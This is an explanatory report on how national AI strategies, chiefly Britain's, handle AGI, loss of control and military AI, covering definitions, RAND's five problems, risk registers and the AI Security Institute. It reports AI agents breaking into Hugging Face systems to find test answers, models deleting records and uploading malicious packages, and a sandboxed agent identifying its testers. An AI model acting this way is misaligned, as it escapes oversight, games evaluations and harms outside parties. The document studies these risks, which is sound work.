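# AGI and existential risk in national strategy, alongside military uses of AI

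## What governments mean by AGI, existential risk and defence use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Over the past five years, several governments have begun to discuss such systems in their national AI strategies, which set out their aims for AI across the economy, the state and security. Some even mention the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI altogether. The same governments are speeding up their military use of AI.

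An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most harms from AI, including most military ones, fall far short of that. The exception most often proposed is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alignment aims to prevent this at the source. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (October 2023) describes it as ensuring that a system's goals and behaviours accord with human values and intentions. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy and security on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it has human-level intelligence. "Super Intelligence", with capitals, has been the US executive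 branch's name for AI of every kind since September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that its legal meaning is for now the same as that of "artificial intelligence".

### How far the definitions of AGI differ

*Annex III*, a glossary from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, defines it more loosely, as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A model that outperforms people at law, medicine and programming but fails at one unusual family of visual puzzles would be AGI under the Senate bill but not under the ICO's definition. The words "with the potential to" make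 the bill's definition looser still, since a system might qualify before anyone had seen it do the tasks.

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress enacted an altered version of the bill's plan for a Pentagon committee on AGI as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. Congress kept the term "artificial general intelligence" but dropped the definition. It told the committee to make policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. That relative wording works without a definition, but it leaves the Pentagon to judge when AGI is near.

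Companies and researchers have other definitions of AGI, several of which have been collected by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and placed the chatbots of the day on the lowest, so on that scale a weak form of AGI already existed. Military use was part of the idea of AGI from early on. The oldest definition in the collection, from a 1997 discussion of international security, required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

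The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found that writers often use the terms for advanced AI interchangeably. As a result, two ministries can agree on every technical fact and still disagree over whether AGI is five years away, and a duty that begins "when AGI arrives" could start years earlier or later depending on which definition applies. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, avoided the problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* by relying on consensus. It called it plausible that the coming years would bring capabilities "widely acknowledged" as AGI.

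### Four dangers

Strategies that mention "AI risk" often merge four dangers that have different causes and call for different remedies.

The most familiar risk is misuse by others, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by scientists serving in a personal capacity, warns that advanced capabilities may let novices use AI maliciously in fields from fraud to biotechnology. The natural remedies are limits on access, screening of users and policing.

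An accident is harm that a government's or company's own AI system causes against its operators' wishes, when they can still stop the system and repair the damage. The British discussion paper cites medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients. A military equivalent would be targeting software that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. The remedy is to test systems before use and have a person who can intervene.

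A rival's lead means that another state gains power by building or adopting better AI, without any malfunction or criminal involvement. Governments tend to respond by moving faster and denying the rival chips, know-how or models.

Loss of control is the danger most open to dispute, and the British paper described two ways it could happen. People may hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until taking back control becomes too difficult. AI systems may also act to gain influence and reduce human control. To do so, they would need both a disposition to act that way, which could come from a malicious instruction or unintended goals, and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The paper added that for the outcome to be catastrophic, AI would have to be given, or to gain, some control over systems with significant impacts, "such as military or financial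 systems". That condition ties the long-term risk to defence policy, because a ministry that connects AI to weapons and command networks, even for good reasons, provides part of what the scenario requires.

Treating the four separately makes it harder for a government to take credit for work it has not done. A programme against AI-assisted bioterrorism does little to prevent loss of control, and a faster procurement schedule does nothing to prevent it. Yet in Section 1535 Congress asked one committee to deal with misuse, human override of AI and adversaries' pursuit of AGI, without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

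### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the defence department, published one attempt to sort out the national security problems raised by AGI. Mitre presented it to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He opened by asking what the US government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of human programmers.

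His five problems are these:

- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly yield a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", one that finds and exploits so many weaknesses that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
- Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. It could alter the contest between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between centralised and decentralised command.
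- Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Mitre granted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building it, but argued that advances in other fields are lowering the practical barriers too.
- Artificial entities. AGI might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right. If misaligned it could cause unintended harm, and in the extreme case its objectives would give it an incentive to resist being switched off.
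- Instability. The race to AGI might itself bring on a conflict, since states act on what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are both forms of a rival's lead (or one's own), empowered nonexperts are a case of misuse, and artificial entities cover loss of control. Ordinary accidents have no heading, and Mitre mentions unintentional harm only in connection with misaligned AGI. This seems a real gap in a list meant for defence officials, because a military that adopts AI quickly will have accidents long before it faces an AGI that resists shutdown. Instability is not among the four dangers above, but it should be added to them in any discussion of strategy, because it arises from how states react to the other dangers and can do harm even if AGI never comes.

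RAND's list does not rank the problems, and Mitre has acknowledged that this creates difficulty. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which he stressed that progress on one problem could unintentionally worsen another.

### Why the same facts lead to opposite advice

Nearly all official writing on advanced AI draws on two framings. The safety framing treats it as a hazard in itself, whoever holds it, while the defence framing treats it as an advantage to gain and to deny to rivals.

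Suppose government testers find that a new model discovers and exploits unknown software flaws better than any human team. An official focused on safety would want to hold back the release, warn other countries (perhaps including hostile ones) and slow the next training run until safeguards catch up. A defence official might want to give the model to the military's cyber command, classify the finding and speed up the next training run, because a rival will probably have the same capability within a year. Both officials accept the test result, but they disagree about whether the system or its owner is the greater danger, how long a lead would last, and whether the rival would show restraint in return.

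The argument for speed depends most on whether a lead would last. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. US Vice President J. D. Vance gave a version of it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the belief holds only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. He rejects all three conditions, and disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

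His case is stronger on the first point than on the second. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and it is not obvious that findings about car emissions apply to model testing. The figure on performance gaps is also limited, because it compares models rather than armed forces. Mitre told the Senate that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. If so, countries with similar models could still differ greatly in military power. This weakens the case for racing to build the most advanced models but leaves a strong case for rapid military adoption, which carries its own risk of accidents.

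Another position borrows from both framings. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend extending the US lead over China because a lead gives time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. Their list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues, also includes a recommendation for technology that would let mutually distrustful parties verify an agreement on AI. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a government using the extra time for safety, which competition does not oblige it to do. Mitre (2025) takes a similarly mixed position. In a video accompanying his testimony, he urged the government to look for paths to a wonder weapon and to have plans ready for both a loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough.

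The framings agree on two measures. One is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect the model itself. A thief who copies them gets the capability without paying for the training, and may remove the safeguards. Officials worried about China and officials worried about reckless users both want to prevent that. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Section 6601 of the same American defence act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on preventing hostile states from stealing or sabotaging advanced AI.

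The other is testing for knowledge useful in making weapons. The British institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its work covers cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In the United States, six companies promised in September 2026 to monitor their models for much the same capabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Agreement on testing probably ends once the results are in, because a finding that a model is good at cyber attack is a reason both to restrict it and to acquire it.

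### What has changed since 2021

When governments first wrote about AGI, they had little evidence beyond theory and small laboratory demonstrations. As late as October 2023, the UK government described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The risk is still disputed, though the evidence has changed since then.

The best-known event took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. According to the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. The company later called the agents'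 actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

How much the break-in shows about the extreme scenario is a matter of judgement. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures on the question. The published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), describes the break-in as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, with two main elements missing: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over fully. Those are large differences. By the British paper's two conditions, the incident is good evidence that agents can get past containment,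 but weaker evidence that they are disposed to reduce human control, since they seem to have crossed the boundary for the sake of a test score. The incident began as an accident, but for some days it also came close to the UN panel's idea of loss of control, which the Hindustan Times gives as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

It was not an isolated case. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models under evaluation mistakenly had internet access. One model, Opus 4.7, reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reports of such events, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents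 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The trend deserves less weight than the individual cases, because public attention also raises the count and the threshold for an "incident" is far below catastrophe.

The second body of evidence concerns AI that does AI research. If AI systems could build more capable successors with little or no human work, which is called recursive self-improvement, progress might become too fast for any government to respond. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, the British institute collected the developers' figures and warned that existing safeguards might not hold for stronger systems. According to a summary of the letter in the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less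 than one per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work each day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.

Developers have handed much of the labour of research to machines, as these numbers indicate, but research may not have sped up in proportion, because much of the work in six days of agent activity may be unnecessary. Most of the statistics are developers' assessments of their own systems. Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model, and no one has yet demonstrated a self-sustaining acceleration. Shortages of computing power or training data, or AI's weakness at interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but consider it much less clear how far this will accelerate capabilities.

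Partial automation is still a concern. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and errors that those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. The British paper described this gradual handover of control in 2023, and it can happen without a hostile AI.

### Five questions for comparing governments

A government can name loss of control in a strategy at almost no cost. Five questions help to establish how much such a statement amounts to:

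1. What is the wording? It matters whether the text names AGI, loss of control or only "risks", whether it includes a definition, and which of the four dangers it covers.
2. Which office has the task? A named body with staff can answer for results, whereas a sentence addressed to government as a whole binds nobody in particular.
3. How much money does the office have, and how much of it is for the long-term risk as opposed to AI in general?
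4. What powers does it have? An office that can demand access to a model, or stop its release, is in a different position from one that depends on a company's goodwill.
5. How does it stand to the defence side? The office may advise the armed forces, belong to them, compete with them for funds and people, or have no say over military AI at all.

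## The United Kingdom's 2021 strategy and the Office for AI

On 22 September 2021 the British government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan of about 65 pages. In it, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This statement appears in "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", a section of four short paragraphs on page 60. Most of the rest of the strategy concerns growth: skills, data, computing power, investment, trade and the use of AI in business and public services.

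Ministers listed 39 key actions at the front of the strategy, two of which deal with long-term danger. Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning" to increase its awareness of AI safety. It would also work with defence, the security services and researchers on catastrophic risks, with a deadline of twelve months "and beyond".

### What ministers wrote about AGI

Ministers had already raised AGI on pages 17 and 18, under the heading "The longer term". They conceded that since the 1950s the promised results of AI had always been about 20 years away. They wrote that AGI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about AI that does not share human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would give priority to existing systems. It would also watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and "actively direct the technology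 in a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

The last of these, directing the technology, is a bigger commitment than anything on page 60 because it takes money or legal powers. Page 60 includes no funding and only one legal power, over investment.

The government defined AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but left AGI undefined. Neither passage mentions extinction or explains how an unaligned AGI would do harm. Page 60 mentions AGI alongside deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure, which are all forms of misuse. Its closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

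The web version of the UK's *National AI Strategy* cites three works in footnotes to support the earlier passage: a 2016 *Technology Review* article on existential risk from AI, Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), and a 2021 paper on AI ethics from GCHQ, the government's own signals intelligence agency.

### Where the wording came from

Three months earlier, in June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had published *Future Proof*, a report on the dangers Britain should prepare for after Covid-19. In it, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach, including existential risks. They concentrated on biological threats and AI because they thought policymakers were neglecting both. They warned that human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" would be an extreme risk, and cited a survey of hundreds of scientists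 whose median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040.

Ministers did not cite *Future Proof* beside their passage on AGI, so the case for its influence rests on timing and close resemblance. *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, recommended spending £600,000 a year to track progress in AI research, £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government, and £35 million a year on free computing power for research on AI safety and other socially beneficial work. On page 60, ministers promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress" and an evaluation of "technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". The passage covers all three subjects but omits the sums, and it promises only an evaluation of expertise and infrastructure.

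Some of the report's defence proposals have no equivalent on page 60. Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and to press other countries to do the same. Ministers left military AI to the Ministry of Defence.

Angus Mercer, who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had urged the government to put resilience to extreme risks at "the very heart" of its coming AI strategy. He made the request in a launch notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where his co-author Toby Ord worked. The strategy fell well short of this, addressing such risks on a page near the end. It still went further than the government's Integrated Review of security and defence policy, published earlier in 2021, which Ord and colleagues had found "surprisingly light on AI".

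Most commentators at the time focused on subjects other than AGI. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) called *Future Proof* "required reading" for leaders, but took its headline from *Future Proof*'s ideas on risk management. When the strategy came out, Chris Philp, a minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), presented it as a foundation for "the next ten years' growth", according to Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower*. Online, people already worried about existential risk were surprised and pleased that a government had mentioned AGI safety at all.

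Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, read the strategy as primarily a "signalling" document. That description fits the statement on AGI on page 60, which required no spending and committed nobody to a result, although it probably made the subject easier for officials to raise at work.

### The Office for AI and the promises of 2021

The Office for Artificial Intelligence was responsible for carrying out the main promise on page 60. The government had created this small policy unit to take charge of AI policy across departments, as part of its 2018 AI Sector Deal, a package worth nearly £1 billion. The Office also served as secretariat to the AI Council, a group of outside experts who met quarterly.

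The Office belonged jointly to DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Both secretaries of state signed the strategy's foreword, and ministers from both departments signed the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither the strategy's delivery plan nor the Office's web page gives a headcount or budget.

On that page, the Office for Artificial Intelligence described its mission as driving "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI, which it pursued by engaging with organisations and securing public trust. It had no regulatory powers, so it could not require a company to let it inspect a model. Ministers had therefore asked the unit responsible for promoting the technology to assess its long-term dangers. The Office also had to deliver the strategy's other actions, which gave it good reason to put those with near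 deadlines first.

| Promise in 2021 | Owner named in the strategy | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | Absorbed: the Office closed as a separate unit in 2024 |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | "The government" | Absorbed: the AI Security Institute now tests frontier models |
| Use investment screening against "potentially concerning actors" | "The government" | Kept: a dedicated unit runs the screening |
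| Review the approach to emerging technologies in a resilience strategy | None | Kept in part: a resilience plan exists, but AI fits poorly into it |
| Explain how the armed forces develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | Kept late: the ministry published its strategy in 2022 |
| Consider "narrow and more general AI" as a "top-level security issue" | Central government and the "national security apparatus" | Kept in form: AI policy moved to the centre of government in 2026 |
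| Work with defence and researchers to prevent catastrophic risks | None | Absorbed, largely by the AI Security Institute |

Ministers also expected a national research programme's emphasis on AI theory to "support safety", though this was more a hope than an assigned task.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and the Office for AI became part of its AI Policy Directorate. The Office's name was dropped on 6 February 2024, the date of the government's response to a consultation on AI regulation (UK government, 2024). UKAuthority reported that Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, told Parliament AI had become central to the department's wider work. She added that the department was strengthening both the new directorate and the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

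Her explanation is plausible, and the change did not necessarily weaken the work. The institute could test models, which the Office never did. But after the change no named body had the duty to coordinate an assessment across government. The closest thing to the promised assessment is probably the government's October 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI, published two years after the strategy and shortly before Sunak's international summit on AI safety.

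In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, announced the move of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. It also announced an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. On paper, AI now has the central position that the phrase "top-level security issue" implied. But the Taskforce's stated purpose is to drive overall strategy and unlock opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", a list that omits security.

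The unit that administers the National Security and Investment Act has moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to Claire Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the professional body for computing. The Act lets ministers block or set conditions on the purchase of sensitive companies, so they can keep a hostile state from buying a British AI laboratory. It does not affect whether the laboratory's models are aligned. Investment screening, the promise the government kept most fully, therefore addresses misuse and the risk of a rival gaining the lead much more than it addresses AGI.

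*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written by Heloise Dunlop for the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the latest reorganisation on the grounds that DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation. It also noted that the new AI minister has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which hosts the Government Digital Service. Two weeks after the reorganisation was announced, a committee of MPs complained that nobody knew where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. These complaints are about disruption, which may pass. The record since 2021 is more worrying for long-term risk, because the policy team that inherited the Office for AI's task has changed department twice and lost its name once in under four years.

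### Why AI fits badly in a risk register

The 2021 strategy left part of the problem to the government's planning for national emergencies. Britain, like many countries, bases that planning on a risk register, a list of things that could go badly wrong. Officials write a scenario for each risk, usually a "reasonable worst case". They estimate how likely it is within a fixed period and how much harm it would do, then rank the risks on a grid. The full version is the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the public one is the National Risk Register.

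In its simplest form the ranking follows expected harm:

expected harm per year = probability per year × harm if it happens

If a flood would cost £2 billion and records show five such floods in a century, its probability is 1 in 20 a year and its expected harm is £100 million a year. There are no records for an AI disaster that would cost £1 trillion, so officials have to ask experts, and its rank depends almost entirely on which expert they believe. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year gives an expected harm of £1 billion a year, far above the flood, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives £10 million, far below it.

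*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper takes these limits from works of 2018 and 2021, and the government was already reviewing its method in 2021, so the figures may be out of date. The two-year limit probably matters more than the likelihood threshold. In *Future Proof*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year, some 180 times the threshold. But even an official who was certain that dangerous AI was five years away would score it at zero under the two-year limit.

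A short horizon helps departments focus on emergencies they may soon have to handle, but preparing for AI may take longer than the horizon allows.

Covid-19 showed that the method can fail even for a familiar kind of danger. Ord and colleagues pointed out that the register in force when the pandemic began put deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100. Influenza had topped the register since 2008, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans for it did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

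Britain lists AI among its national risks as a "chronic" risk, the government's term for one that does its damage gradually. The government analyses chronic risks separately from acute ones, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The chronic category suits job losses, misinformation or the slow handover of decisions to machines, but it fits a sudden loss of control poorly. The Hugging Face break-in was over in three days, and any government response would have had to come within hours.

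In 2021, *Future Proof* had proposed keeping the risk register but changing who was accountable for it. Each relevant department would have a unit of two to six civil servants responsible for extreme risks. A Chief Risk Officer would assign risks to ministers, check their plans and rate both the likelihood of each event and the country's vulnerability. An independent institute, answerable to Parliament, would audit the results. *Future Proof* put the cost at £8.3 million a year. Ord's (2021) working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, made the same case. *Future Proof* acknowledged that the arrangement might look like one more isolated institution, but argued that the main failing was a lack of accountability, with urgent business always pushing extreme risks aside. The later history of the Office for AI fits this diagnosis, though the plan would still have needed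 someone to judge how likely an AI catastrophe was.

### Planning for capabilities instead of likelihoods

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, most of them from a research programme run by the British charity Arcadia Impact, proposed a way to plan without that judgement. Defence and emergency planners already use their approach, capability-based planning, for other dangers. Officials ask what the government would need to be able to do across many different disasters, rather than which disaster is most likely. For example, without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented cloud computers, they can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to order a shutdown.

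The method has three steps:

1. Build a library of scenarios. The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyber attack. Within each class it varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether recursive self-improvement had occurred, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. The aim was variety, because a lopsided library skews everything that follows. In an older American exercise, 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.
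2. Rate each government capability against each scenario. Raters ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
3. Apply a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for every scenario in which it is relevant, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Likelihood does not enter the sum. Other rules count only capabilities that would change the outcome, or only those that matter in the very worst cases.

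In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios. Existing institutions could partly cope with the biological and cyber crises. They did much worse on loss of control and concentration of power, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32 per cent.

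These results are weak evidence about what Britain needs. The researchers did the rating themselves, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and they describe their assessments as underpowered. Coordination unsurprisingly helps in almost any emergency. The result for loss of control is more interesting, but it depends on the raters' guesses about a crisis that no government has faced.

The method also depends partly on prediction. If every scenario counts equally, choosing which scenarios to include takes the place of assigning probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide whether to spend more on containing a runaway model than on flood defences. The ratings cannot settle that, but they can reveal gaps that would matter under almost any forecast.

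The British government could already try this in its National Capabilities Assessment, which the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 added to test whether the state could respond to a wide range of emergencies. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" had the job of finding weaknesses in it. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk. The assessment still lacks a set of AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science published five possible AI futures for 2030 in June 2026, but they describe what the world might look like without specifying what the state would have to do.

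The Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities would be needed across departments in an AI crisis. Their cheapest recommendation, which does not depend on the pilot's scores, is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance.

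## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a team of British government researchers who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and study how to keep the models under control. It now does most of the monitoring that ministers promised in 2021 but, like the Office for AI, it cannot force companies to act.

### From taskforce to institute

In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. Rishi Sunak asked them about the dangers of AI as well as its economic benefits. The three agreed to give government experts early access to their newest models for safety tests. No other country had such an arrangement at the time, according to PulseHub's *Inside Britain's bold experiment in AI safety* (2025), a Russian-language account of the institute's first years.

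The experts belonged to a taskforce that the government had announced a month earlier with £100 million of funding. In November 2023 Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This mission obliges the institute to find out about such advances but not to prevent anything.

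The institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, several before release, to see how useful they would be in biological, chemical and cyber attacks and whether their developers could lose control of them. It had also released a free testing tool that companies and other governments adopted. But PulseHub noted that the institute rarely published its results or said whether companies had acted on them.

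The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says the institute's American counterpart is allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the institute. The institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, although its website still listed it under DSIT in late November.

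The institute has no legal powers over developers. Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised ministers for not having introduced a bill. It proposed making the institute the regulator, as part of a wider case for prohibiting superintelligence. That winter, DSIT maintained that existing regulators already covered AI and could keep pace with it, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

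### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, J. D. Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris, and many observers connected the renaming to his remarks. The timing is consistent with US influence but does not prove it.

Under its new name, the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, on the security risks of frontier AI. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change.

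Kyle argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists, not politicians. He listed their subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and "how AI could undermine human control".

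The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, objected to the exclusion of bias. The objection has some force, because biased systems for screening job applicants or benefit claims do harm now, and a government team with privileged access to models is well placed to look for the cause. The counterargument is that British equality law already applies to employers and public bodies that use such systems, while nobody else in government could test whether a model would help someone build a bomb.

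The new name also raised a doubt about whether the institute would still address the long-term risk. "Security" ordinarily means protection against an enemy. A model that escapes its operators' control while pursuing a badly chosen goal involves no enemy, so an institute that took its name literally might come to focus on hackers and terrorists and neglect the risk that had led Sunak to take an interest. Kyle tried to rule this out in a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, *Letter AI Security Institute*, which cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

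### What the research shows

The minister's promise of continuity was wrong about bias. When Sunak launched the institute in 2023, the government said it would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The 2025 announcement dropped bias from the institute's remit.

The institute published a new research agenda in May 2025, three months after it was renamed. techUK (2025), the trade association for British technology companies, summarised it as covering risks from models' autonomous behaviour as well as from misuse. The agenda also kept some social questions, including whether AI could manipulate people's opinions or disrupt society on a large scale. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

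In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described work on when and why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. In an experiment published the same week, it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment intended to keep the agent from learning about or affecting anything outside. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters for all of the institute's other tests, because a model that can tell who is testing it may be able to behave well only during the test, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how it will act in use.

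Kyle's assurance on loss of control has held up, and the institute appears to do more such work than it did before. But it published so little in its first year or so that some of the apparent growth may only be in publishing. A breakdown of staff or spending by subject would settle the matter, and would also show how much of the budget goes to loss of control compared with weapons, crime and cyber attack.

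### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's best-known test is a cyber exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey of the target to control of the whole network. The model has to carry out the attack on its own. Older cyber tests mostly pose separate puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits one flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Real intruders need many such successes in sequence.

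In April 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts. It finished three, becoming the first model to finish any. In May a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, finished six out of ten.

A simple calculation shows why a score like this can rise suddenly. If a model has the same probability p of getting through each step, and the steps are independent, then:

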